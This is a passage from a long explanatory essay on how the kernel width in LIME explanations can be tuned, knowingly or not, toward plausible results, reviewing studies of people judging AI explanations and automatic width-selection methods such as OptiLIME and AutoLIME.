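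This is compatible with the earlier result that agreement at the first width keeps its full ratio of 4.5, because the two results answer different questions. The ratio measures what one fully reported result implies about one model. Gelman and Loken are concerned with how often a way of working leads to false findings, which depends on what the analyst would have done next. When the model does not behave as expected, his way of working still ends in agreement 67% of the time. The 67% matters to anyone who relies on the bank's explanations in general without seeing how each one was produced.

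An analyst can tune an explanation toward what he expects without intending to. *people are missing the point on wansink* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, warns that talk of cheating misleads honest researchers into concluding that their work must be fine because they haven't cheated. An analyst tuning LIME is in the same position, because he has falsified nothing and each kernel width he tried was a reasonable choice.

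### Is domain knowledge a legitimate check?

The obvious defence of tuning by plausibility is that analysts should use what they know. If a credit model appears to reward debt, something has probably gone wrong, and it would be odd to ignore that. Ribeiro and colleagues argue for LIME partly on these grounds, since people who know a subject can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it.

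Their experiments partly support the defence. They compared their classifier for atheism and Christianity posts, which relied on words such as "Posting", with a version trained on cleaned data. The original scored higher on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers recruited online saw explanations from both. They knew a little about religion and were not machine-learning experts, but they were good at picking the classifier that would do better in the real world. In another test, workers marked words they thought the worse classifier shouldn't use, and Ribeiro and colleagues deleted those words and retrained it. After three rounds of this, which took under 11 minutes of work in all, it did much better on the web pages.

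In both tests, the workers used their knowledge to judge explanations they could not adjust. When they disliked an explanation, they rejected or changed the model, and a separate set of web pages showed whether they had been right. An analyst who changes the kernel width uses the same knowledge to change the explanation instead of the model, and he can check the result only against his own expectation.

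Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known experiment shows what the analyst could lose by tuning for plausibility. To see whether people would notice a bad classifier, they deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

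The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

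| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look. Still, the change is large, and it depended on an explanation that most people would call implausible. An expert on dogs would expect the ears, eyes or muzzle to matter. If someone had adjusted LIME until it highlighted the muzzle, the students would have seen a plausible explanation of a useless classifier. Changing the kernel width alone might not have hidden the snow, because the width matters less for images than for tables. On an unbinned table, changing the width could hide a similar flaw much more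 easily.

Some implausible explanations really are artefacts of a bad width, but in the invented example most are correct. At a preset width, an unexpected sign appears in 7% of all cases because the explanation is wrong about a model that behaves as expected (0.7 × 0.1), and in 24% because the model really doesn't behave as expected (0.3 × 0.8). An analyst who tunes away an implausible explanation is therefore removing a true finding about three quarters of the time.

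If the analyst is 95% sure of the model beforehand, about 70% of the implausible explanations are errors, so it is reasonable to distrust them. But a plausible explanation then raises his confidence only from 95% to 99%, so he learns little from LIME either way. Prior knowledge is therefore a good reason to correct an explanation only when it is so strong that the explanation adds almost nothing.

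BayLIME is a more open way to use prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues average the coefficients fitted to the samples with prior coefficients, which might come from explanations of similar cases, another explanation method or tests of the model. The user sets how many samples the prior counts for, so a reader can see how much it contributed to the result.

This makes the expectation visible, but the kernel width still decides how much it matters. Take the earlier calculation with ten features and 5,000 rows, and let the prior count as 20 rows of full weight. If the method takes the kernel weights at face value, the prior supplies about 1% of each coefficient at the default width of 2.37. At a width of 0.5, where the samples have almost no weight, it supplies about 98%. Zhao and colleagues count robustness to kernel settings among BayLIME's advantages and give the prior's independence from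 the kernel as the reason. At narrow widths, that can mean the explanation is stable because it repeats what the user put in. (They can also estimate how much each row should count from the data, which would change these shares.)

A wrong explanation that matches expectations can do more harm than an odd one, because it gives nobody a reason to question it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation fits the doctor's understanding of the case, even though the AI model itself does not fit that understanding.

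### When the selection is deliberate

Everything so far applies to an analyst who wants to know the truth, but someone who wants a particular explanation can deliberately look for a neighbourhood that produces it.

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, study a version in which the analyst varies the model. Many models can predict a dataset about equally well while relying on different features, and automated tools now train large numbers of them. X-hacking means searching these models for one that is accurate enough to defend and also has the desired explanation. On 23 public datasets, they checked whether the most important feature of a standard random forest could drop out of the top three in a more accurate model. An hour's automated search found no such model for about a third of the datasets, while for a similar share nearly every more accurate model met this condition.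 In a longer search, they tried to play down 92 features and failed with 20 of them. They present no evidence that anyone has X-hacked in practice.

They find that X-hacking depends on overlap between features. If one feature carries information that others also carry, a model can rely on the others instead. They conclude that if all the features are independent, shifting importance between them must reduce accuracy. Choosing a kernel width has no such limit. The cubic model has only one feature, and its coefficient still changes sign. Accuracy can't reveal the choice either, because the model stays the same.

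Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, consider the organisation that supplies the explanation, such as a bank answering a refused applicant. They list LIME's kernel width among the things it could exploit, along with the number of samples and the random variation between runs. The chosen explanation would still be technically correct, which makes it hard to challenge. Following earlier work, they distinguish cooperative contexts, where a company's data scientists debug their own model and several explanations may help them, from adversarial ones, where the bank has a reason to conceal discrimination. The paper describes how manipulation is possible and why someone might do it but, like the work on X-hacking, doesn't measure how often it happens.

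### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to fix the kernel width before seeing any explanation. In the example, this restores the likelihood ratio to 4.5. The analyst also has to fix everything else that can change the explanation, including the bins, the distance measure, the sampling and the random seed. Otherwise he can rerun LIME at the same width until he likes the result. Sharma and colleagues similarly think that registering an analysis plan in advance could help if it covers the whole range of models and settings. A width fixed in advance can still be a bad one. In Kopper's simulations, the libraries' defaults missed the local slope, and committing to a default in advance would not have helped.

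*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that open criticism is more useful than advance commitment, because critics can ask about tests the researcher never considered as well as tests the researcher ran and suppressed. For LIME, this is a good argument when the critics can query the model. A colleague who doubts the kernel width can try ten others in a few minutes, but a refused loan applicant can't.

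Outsiders may also be unable to tell from an explanation alone that someone selected it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that describe how a case would have to change to get a different decision. It concludes that cherry-picking can look just like ordinary variation, even under strong assumptions about transparency. Reproducing a published explanation can't show that nobody discarded alternatives. The paper therefore favours constraints set in advance over checks afterwards. The same applies to kernel widths, since anyone can reproduce the bank's second explanation exactly without learning about the first.

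Reporting the explanations from a sweep of kernel widths addresses this problem, because readers also see the unwelcome results. Sharma and colleagues propose a similar check for models, in which a reviewer would train many reasonable alternatives, plot the resulting explanations as a histogram and see whether the published one lies in the tail.

Someone still has to choose the range and spacing of the sweep. For the cubic model, the ten widths from 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.5 give eight positive slopes, one negative and one of zero. The six widths from 0.1 to 3.2, each double the last, give two positive slopes and four negative. The number of widths that agree therefore means little without a reason for the spacing. Reporting the whole sweep prevents selective reporting but doesn't remove confirmation bias, because readers can still favour the part that suits them.

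A single score for the whole sweep could also hide a lot. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose one for collections of models. For each feature, they compute the share of good models in which it is among the most important, then subtract the largest share from 1. For a sweep of ten widths, the score would be 0.4 if debt were in the top three at six widths and no other feature were there at more. They interpret a score of zero as leaving no room for manipulation, but that doesn't follow, because debt could be in the top three at every width while income, which might be the feature in dispute, moved in and out.

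Hiding the feature names keeps plausibility out of the tuning. One person tunes LIME on a table whose columns are numbered 1 to 10, using criteria such as stability or a good fit at the instance, and passes the final width to someone else, who restores the names. Medical trials blind their assessors for the same reason, although there seems to be no published test of the idea for LIME. The procedure requires two people, or one disciplined person. The values may still reveal what a column measures, since a whole number between 18 and 90 is probably an age. The procedure also fails if the second person sees the names, dislikes the result and asks for another width.

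Choosing a kernel width by a numerical score can still be tuning by plausibility. Sarpong and Commey point out that some common scores measure how well an explanation matches what human annotators marked as important. A method can get a perfect score of this kind and still misdescribe a model that relies on other features. An analyst who chooses a width this way is tuning it to the annotators' expectations instead of their own.

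Researchers can test explanations without relying on anyone's expectations by using models whose behaviour is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews to use at most ten features per review, so they knew which words each prediction used. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. Sarpong and Commey instead describe a procedure for text in which the experimenter adds an artificial shortcut to the training data, confirms that the model uses it, and checks whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Zhao and colleagues do much the same with images, using a hidden trigger that makes a network misclassify them.

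If an analyst chooses the width that best recovers the planted feature, that width may not suit the real model, because the right width depends on how the model curves and the planted model may curve differently. Sarpong and Commey similarly note that the planted shortcut has to resemble the fault the analyst is looking for. A strong feature that matters everywhere will probably show up at almost any width, so it can't help the analyst choose one. A better test for choosing the width would plant a feature that matters only in part of the data, such as debt that raises the risk only when income is low.

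Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist, from July 2026, would make some of this routine. One of its ten items covers the distribution of samples that defines the neighbourhood. Another covers the number of samples, the random seeds and a measure of uncertainty. Two more cover evidence that the explanation depends on the model and measures of the explanation's faithfulness and stability. A researcher can test this dependence by retraining the model on shuffled outcomes and checking that the explanation changes.

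That last check would be more useful if the analyst applied it to the whole tuning procedure. He would train a model on shuffled outcomes, so that it has no relationship between debt and default to learn, and then adjust the kernel width as before. If he still gets a sensible explanation most of the time, finding one for the real model is weak evidence. How often he gets one is only a rough estimate of the 67% in the example, because a model can misbehave in ways that shuffling doesn't imitate.

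None of the ten items in the checklist's summary table covers how the researcher chose a setting or how many others they tried first. The analyst at the bank could complete every item truthfully for his second explanation without mentioning the first. One more line would fix that, such as "Width 0.8, the second of two tried; at 1.5, debt had a negative coefficient."

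## What do experiments show about people judging explanations by their expectations?

The bank's analyst and the probabilities in his example are invented. To find out how often real people behave as he does, an experiment would have to record what they expect, let them choose between explanations, and compare their choices with what the model does. Most experiments do only part of this, usually measuring whether people accept an AI system's answer when it comes with an explanation.

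This research is fairly young. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, observed that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuition of what makes a good explanation, so the methods' designers were also going by plausibility. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) covered twenty biases and mental shortcuts that could mislead someone reading a rule-based model, but found no psychological study of them that focused on machine learning. Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, systematically reviewed research on explainable AI and identified four main ways in which cognitive biases affect explanation systems or are affected by them.

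### Accepting explanations of wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers in 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the model's prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They did not see the name of the predicted class, so they had to rely on the explanation.

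Two of the methods, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps that colour the parts of the image that count towards a prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training images.

| Method | Images | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
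| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| GradCAM | Everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet | Everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

The last column gives the ratio of the two percentages, which is a likelihood ratio like the one for the bank's analyst, where 1 means no information. With GradCAM on birds, if half of all predictions were right, 52% of the accepted ones would be right.

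Kim and colleagues call this result confirmation bias, but the term doesn't fit well, because the participants had no obvious prior belief about any particular photograph. Most people can't identify closely related bird species, and the participants didn't know which species the model had predicted. They may have believed that image classifiers are usually right, or tended to agree when unsure, so "over-trust" is a better term because it doesn't assume a cause.

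The agreement task also can't show that the explanations caused the over-trust, because no group rated predictions without them. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because its members, seeing neither class names nor explanations, would have had no relevant information. But their answers would have shown how often people accept a prediction without that information. If that figure were also around 70%, the GradCAM heatmaps would have made little difference.

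With GradCAM, participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap located the object in the photograph. This is also some evidence against the idea that they accepted heatmaps for highlighting the expected place.

In another task, participants compared the explanations for four possible classes of the same image and picked the class they thought was correct. With GradCAM on birds, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right. When it was wrong, they picked correctly 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues also asked which class the model had predicted. Participants identified the model's wrong predictions 53.6% of the time, so they could still learn something about the model from the heatmaps.

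That result is more relevant to LIME, because an analyst who tunes a kernel width wants to know what the model does. The agreement task measures something else, because an explanation can describe the model perfectly even when the prediction is wrong. A participant who accepts such a prediction is mistaken about the bird but may be right about the explanation.

Kim and colleagues repeated the four-way comparison for everyday objects with the class names visible. When the model's prediction was correct, participants' accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. They suggest the names may have led participants to favour heatmaps that neatly covered the named object. This would be judging by expectation, but the differences are small and the explanation is speculative.

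### Heatmaps that look right for the wrong reason

A heatmap can look convincing even if it barely depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), without human participants. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, much like the shuffled-outcome check in the previous section. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced similar heatmaps even with random weights in the upper layers. These heatmaps still traced the outline of the object, as a simple edge detector would.

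In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued that some of these findings could be artefacts of the test images, so a heatmap that stays the same doesn't prove that its method ignores the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a model was defective. The participants relied mainly on the model's predictions rather than the heatmaps.

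GradCAM passed the 2018 tests, yet participants in HIVE accepted two thirds of the wrong bird predictions shown with its heatmaps. A LIME explanation picked from five kernel widths would probably pass too, because LIME uses the model's outputs at every width. The tests are good evidence that appearance is a poor guide, but they wouldn't reveal that an analyst had chosen a width because its explanation looked plausible.

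### When the model departs from human expectations

In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is rather than by its logic. Suppose all birds are animals and no animals can fly. It follows that no birds can fly, but people are more likely to call this argument invalid than the same argument about cats. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested whether this bias affects which explanation method appears best.

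The participants predicted how a language model would answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. One model was good at the task and usually gave the answer a person would give. Another was trained to follow an odd rule: return the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Some passages also contained an extra sentence that misleads models but not people.

The 123 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, answered 35 questions each and saw the model's real answer after every one. Some saw no explanation. The others saw highlights on the ten words ranked most important by either plain gradients or integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The table gives the share of questions on which participants correctly predicted the model's answer, leaving out each person's first 15 questions as practice.

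| Model and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Odd-rule model, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Odd-rule model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Without explanations, participants didn't work out the odd rule. On ordinary passages they gave the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time, even though they kept seeing what the model did. Both kinds of explanation helped a lot, though part of the gain may have come from narrowing the passage to ten words.

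Integrated gradients did better for the good model, and plain gradients did better for the odd one, by up to 11 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the good model would have recommended the method that was less useful for understanding a model with a strange fault. Participants can score well on a good model by giving the answer they believe is true, so a high score doesn't prove that they understood the explanation.

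González and colleagues then asked 48 people to compare explanations from two models and choose the model likely to perform better. When the choice was between the good model and the odd one, participants were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that was not significant. When the alternative was a mediocre model whose answers looked more sensible, accuracy was 52% with integrated gradients and 85% with plain gradients. In this comparison, half of the comments on integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, against about 15% for plain gradients.

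Those complaints matter for anyone who tunes by plausibility, because participants may have been objecting to correct explanations. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients described the models more faithfully, since their experiment measured how useful the explanations were to people, not whether they were true of the model.

The same experiment weakens some of the evidence for using domain knowledge as a check. In Ribeiro and colleagues' test with newsgroup posts, people were good at picking the better of two classifiers from LIME explanations. González and colleagues point out that one of those classifiers clearly went against human intuition. People may do much worse at choosing between two models that both look reasonable, which is the choice a bank is more likely to face.

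### A bias that researchers noticed in themselves

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, use the term "explanation confirmation bias" for judging an explanation by whether it looks the way one expected.

The researchers noticed themselves judging explanations by their expectations. Before their main experiment, they inspected heatmaps for a language model's answers to questions about short texts. They considered a heatmap good if it highlighted the words they would have chosen, and were "disappointed and frustrated" if it didn't.

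Pafla and colleagues also relied partly on human expectations to choose how many words to highlight. They had to choose a number because their two automatic methods give every word a score. In the first part of the study, 40 people answered questions and either highlighted the relevant words or explained their answers in writing. Those who highlighted marked about 15 words on average, so the researchers showed only the top 15 words from each automatic method, hoping to make the heatmaps more "human-like". Beyond 15 words, the heatmaps from one of the methods gained little overlap with the human ones.

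This was a sensible way to make the heatmaps readable, and Pafla and colleagues, unlike the bank's analyst, reported it openly. But it is a real case of researchers setting a parameter to make explanations look more like what people expect.

In the main experiment, 136 people judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. They believed all the answers and explanations came from an AI, although people had made some of the highlights used as explanations. Participants rated the human highlights about 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. Yet they judged 72% of the answers correctly with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients and 79% with no highlights.

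The differences in accuracy weren't significant, so they don't show that the more plausible explanation did harm. Each condition had only about 15 people, and Pafla and colleagues say that the study was too small to find or rule out small effects. The study shows more clearly that participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers across all conditions. Those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.38. That was likely given that half the answers were wrong, and the correlation could be weaker with a more accurate AI.

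Participants rated the human highlights as higher in quality than integrated gradients when the answer was correct, but not when it was wrong. This may mean that participants agreed on which words should matter, as Pafla and colleagues infer, but nobody asked participants what they expected to see. Highlighting only the AI's answer worked about as well as the human highlights, and both saved time compared with integrated gradients, so participants may instead have preferred explanations that helped them find the answer.

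### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed expectations from the task. They showed 200 people charts of artificial data over time and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. As an explanation, they highlighted the part of the chart that the decision supposedly depended on. Because they had generated both the data and the decisions, they could control how accurate the explanation was. The highlighted region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it.

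Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did well above chance, and some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

In Baer and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This is the most important finding for tuning, because it suggests that an analyst's sense that he understands a LIME explanation may be least reliable when the explanation is partly wrong. The result needs repeating, since it comes from an exploratory analysis rather than a test of the main hypotheses, which were registered in advance.

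When people have expectations, they often say they prefer explanations that match them. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants compared explanations of algorithmic decisions, including loan approvals, and wrote down their reasons. Some favoured explanations they could easily accept given what they already believed, and wrote comments such as "income matters." This preference seemed to vary with how much professional knowledge the decision required. These are stated reasons, so they can't show how much the participants' beliefs affected their choices.

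Experiments that measure behaviour have given mixed results. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied people judging news articles with AI assistance. Participants' confidence rose even when the AI's prediction differed from the reference label, and 35% of comments agreed with the AI's reasoning while 8% strongly disagreed. The explanations often reinforced people's judgements but led some participants to reconsider. Political leanings had little effect on decisions.

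*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested for confirmation bias and didn't find strong evidence of it. The study included combined explanations whose parts conflicted. Participants found these useful even though they didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because people could pick out the part they already agreed with. If so, they should have changed their minds less often and become more confident than participants who saw other explanations. But participants mostly kept their initial decisions whichever explanation they saw, so the conflicting explanations had no clear effect of their own. This doesn't show that participants were unbiased, since a general reluctance to change one's mind would produce the same pattern.

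Prior knowledge can also protect people. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), some explanations were designed to win trust in wrong answers. When participants relied on their own knowledge, their average trust was 4.47 for these answers and 5.76 for the others. Participants who relied on general trust in AI showed no such sensitivity. The study didn't assign people to rely on their knowledge, so those who did may have differed in other ways or faced easier questions.

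This is less reassuring for LIME than it looks, because people could notice that an answer is wrong without noticing that an explanation misdescribes the model.

Showing evidence on both sides may help more. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of answers from large language models, with 25 participants per condition. It defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a participant judged correct. False trust was lowest when participants saw both the merits and the demerits of an answer. A sweep of kernel widths might help in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

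### How strong is the evidence?

There is fairly strong evidence that end users often accept wrong answers when an explanation comes with them. This happened with photographs, reading questions and news articles. It is less clear how much of this the explanations cause, because HIVE had no group without explanations, and in Pafla and colleagues' experiment the groups without them did about as well as the others.

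The evidence that end users accept explanations because they match their expectations is only moderate. The best experimental support comes from González and colleagues, who found that changing the model reversed the ranking of two methods. Stated preferences also support the claim, but the misinformation study found no clear effect. End users also rarely choose a kernel width. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) notes that users may not understand, or even know about, the settings that shape an explanation.

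The evidence is weaker for data scientists, who do choose such settings. The studies by Kaur and colleagues and by Krishna and colleagues suggest that intuition plays a part in how data scientists judge explanations, but both used fixed explanations. Pafla and colleagues' account of their own reactions comes closer to describing tuning, but it is an anecdote from three researchers.

None of these experiments had people tune a kernel width. The claim that analysts stop at the first width that gives the expected explanation is therefore an inference from how people react to explanations they can't adjust.

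A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give data scientists a model whose local effects are known and let them adjust the kernel width. They would tell half of them that experts expect debt to raise the predicted risk and the other half that experts expect debt to lower it, then record every width each person tried. If the two groups chose widths that gave the effect of debt opposite signs, the expectation would have caused the difference. The record would also show how many explanations each person discarded before choosing one.

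## Can a rule choose the kernel width instead of the analyst?

If a formula or an automatic search sets the kernel width, the analyst can't adjust it until the explanation looks right. Several methods set the width this way while keeping LIME's sampling, weighting and linear surrogate. Any such method needs a target, which can be the true explanation when researchers know it. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), an automatic search ran 200 trials with LIME widths between 0.5 and 30 and kept the setting whose explanations came closest to masks of the regions that mattered. Real data come without such masks, which is why Amoukou and Brunel call the choice of width "indefinite". The rules in this section instead use substitutes for the true explanation.

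### OptiLIME: the widest kernel that still fits

In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) expect a wider kernel to give more stable coefficients from run to run but fit the model less well. The user sets a target R², and the method looks for the largest width that reaches it. If the trade-off holds, that width gives the most stable coefficients among those that meet the target.

To find it, they give each width $w$ a score based on its fit $R^2(w)$ and the target $T$:

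$$l(w) = \begin{cases} R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) \le T \\ 2T - R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) > T \end{cases}$$

With a target of 0.9, widths with an R² of 0.85 or 0.95 both score 0.85, and a width with an R² of exactly 0.9 gets the highest score, 0.9. Because R² varies between runs, they look for this peak with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for noisy functions. It tries some widths at random, estimates how the score changes with width, and uses that estimate to pick each further width. They also recommend dropping LIME's ridge penalty, since a model's outputs contain no noise.

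Their toy problem has one feature. They generated 100 points from the curve $y = x \sin x + 10$ between 0 and 10, kept 20 at random, and fitted a fifth-degree polynomial, which served as the model to explain. With a target of 0.9, 20 random trials and 40 guided ones, the search returned a width of about 0.3 for one instance. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) reused this curve in *Green LIME* and judged from a plot that a width near 0.25 was reasonable for their own reference point.

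The larger test used NHANES I, a medical dataset with 79 features for 14,407 people. A set of boosted decision trees predicted the risk of death over twenty years. Visani and colleagues show explanations for two randomly chosen people, again with a target of 0.9 but with 10 random and 30 guided trials. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the person aged 65, but by only 0.79 points for the person aged 49. Each search took over two minutes on a laptop.

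The abstract describes these as "meaningful explanations both from a medical and mathematical standpoint". The medical part of that claim is a judgement of plausibility. Age probably matters more at 65 than at 49, but that is a fact about people, which the model may not reflect. The search also gave the two people different kernel widths, so part of the gap between 3.56 and 0.79 could come from averaging over neighbourhoods of different sizes. A direct check would be to change each person's age in the input and see how much the model's output changes.

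### What the stability indices measure

OptiLIME's search uses only R². Visani and colleagues measure stability separately, with two indices from *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020). Both indices range from 0 to 100 and require running LIME several times on the same instance.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares the features that each run selected. For every pair of runs, it divides the number of shared features by the number in each explanation, then averages the results over all pairs. If two runs each select seven features and share five, that pair contributes 71%.

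The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares each feature's coefficients across runs. It computes a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in each run that selected the feature, then takes the share of pairs of intervals that overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over the features.

The overlap test is easy to pass because two intervals of equal length fail to overlap only if the coefficients differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, which happens in about 0.6% of independent pairs. If the intervals have the right length, the CSI is about 99.4 however much the coefficients vary, so a low CSI mainly shows that the intervals are too short.

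The formula in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* can easily make them too short. It estimates the error variance by dividing the weighted squared errors by roughly the number of sampled rows, but a narrow kernel leaves few rows with any influence. The CSI then falls as the kernel narrows. Drawing ten times as many samples would make the coefficients about three times steadier, but it would barely change the CSI, because the intervals would shrink by the same factor. (This follows from the formulas and is not a published finding.)

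A user who would otherwise have run LIME only once can still use the indices to detect unstable explanations. In the same paper, Visani and colleagues applied them to a credit model trained on data from Italian lenders. One group of settings gave consistent explanations and high indices, while a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave low indices. They changed both settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the width. They support the stable explanation on the grounds that it makes economic and financial sense, but warn that a stable explanation can still represent the model poorly.

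### Does the fit fall steadily as the kernel widens?

OptiLIME depends on R² falling and stability rising as the width grows. To test this, Visani and colleagues ran LIME at many widths for every point in the toy dataset. They then fitted logistic curves, which can only rise or only fall, to the R² and CSI values. On average, the curves missed the measured R² by 0.005 and the measured CSI by 0.026, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the R² curves fell and all the CSI curves rose.

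This is good evidence for the case of a smooth model with one feature. The general argument is weaker because it relies on Taylor's theorem, by which a straight line approximates a differentiable function better over shorter distances. The theorem doesn't cover boosted trees, whose outputs jump. It also limits the size of the error, whereas R² compares the error with the total variation in the outputs.

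*s-LIME* reports a different pattern for a random forest trained on wine data. For the two instances plotted, R² never exceeded 0.6 and did not always change in one direction as the kernel widened. The surrogate's coefficients were all zero at narrow widths. *s-LIME* defines R² without kernel weights, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable.

A target of 0.9 may also be unattainable. *s-LIME* tested four kinds of model on each of two tabular datasets, Diabetes and COMPAS, choosing the width with the highest average R² for each combination. LIME's average exceeded 0.9 for only one of the eight, a logistic regression on Diabetes. For the random forests it was 0.58 and 0.30. Choosing a width for each instance would raise these figures, but perhaps not to 0.9. When no width reaches the target, OptiLIME's score is R², so the search returns the best-fitting width it can find.

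If R² falls and then rises again as the width grows, more than one width can meet the same target. For the cubic model from earlier, R² is 0.5 at an effective standard deviation of 0.74, where the slope is −1.3, and again at 2.33, where the slope is +13.3. Both widths get the top score for a target of 0.5, so the search could return a width with either a negative or a positive slope.

A less obvious problem arises where the model's curve is flat. Suppose that near the instance the model has slope $b$ and curvature $c$, and that the neighbourhood is centred on the instance with standard deviation $s$. The line then accounts for

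$$R^2 = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + c^2 s^2/2},$$

and setting this equal to the target $T$ gives

$$s = \frac{|b|}{|c|}\sqrt{\frac{2(1-T)}{T}}.$$

At a peak or a trough the slope is zero, so the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing. A wider kernel would correctly show that the feature has no overall upward or downward effect there, but its R² would be close to zero, so OptiLIME would reject it.

Stadler and colleagues' results fit this formula well. They used OptiLIME to choose widths at 11 evenly spaced points on the toy curve, and the widths ranged from 0.010 to 0.285. The four smallest were at $x$ = 0, 2, 5 and 8, at or next to the four places where the curve is flat. The width was 0.178 at $x = 4$ and 0.010 at $x = 5$, so the explanations of two neighbouring points described the curve at very different scales. For some points, drawing more samples increased the surrogate's error, which Stadler and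 colleagues attribute to a poorly chosen neighbourhood.

Some evidence also favours R². *s-LIME* compared explanations of time series with the segments that simple models were known to use. Overlap with the correct segments was greatest at the widths where R² was highest. R² can therefore help identify which features a simple model uses, but it doesn't determine how large a change in those features the explanation should describe.

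The person running OptiLIME still chooses the target. Visani and colleagues call 0.9 reasonable and suggest lowering it if the result is too unstable. By the formula above, lowering the target from 0.95 to 0.8 more than doubles the width of the neighbourhood. Amoukou and Brunel found on credit data that LIME's coefficients could change considerably with the kernel width, so two defensible targets could produce noticeably different explanations.

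### AutoLIME: choosing the width by the pattern of errors

Porcari, Breschi and Formentin (2025), in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, object that OptiLIME's fixed target makes the trade-off too rigid. AutoLIME has no target for R². It solves one optimisation problem inside another:

1. For a given kernel width, fit the usual weighted linear surrogate.
2. Compute the surrogate's error on every sample, this time without kernel weights, and divide the errors by their typical size at that width.
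3. Add up the Huber losses of these errors, and choose the width with the smallest total.

The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few large errors count for less than they would under squared error. Porcari and colleagues set the boundary between small and large errors at 1.

After the division in step 2, the average squared error is 1 at every width, so the total depends on how the error is spread across samples rather than on its overall size. If every error has size 1, the average Huber loss is 0.5. If 90% of the errors are zero and the rest have size 3.16, the average squared error is still 1, but the average loss is only 0.27. AutoLIME therefore favours a line that follows the model closely for most samples and misses badly on a few.

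Unlike kernel-weighted R², this score tests every width on the same samples. But the user decides how widely to spread those samples, and the spread affects the width AutoLIME selects.

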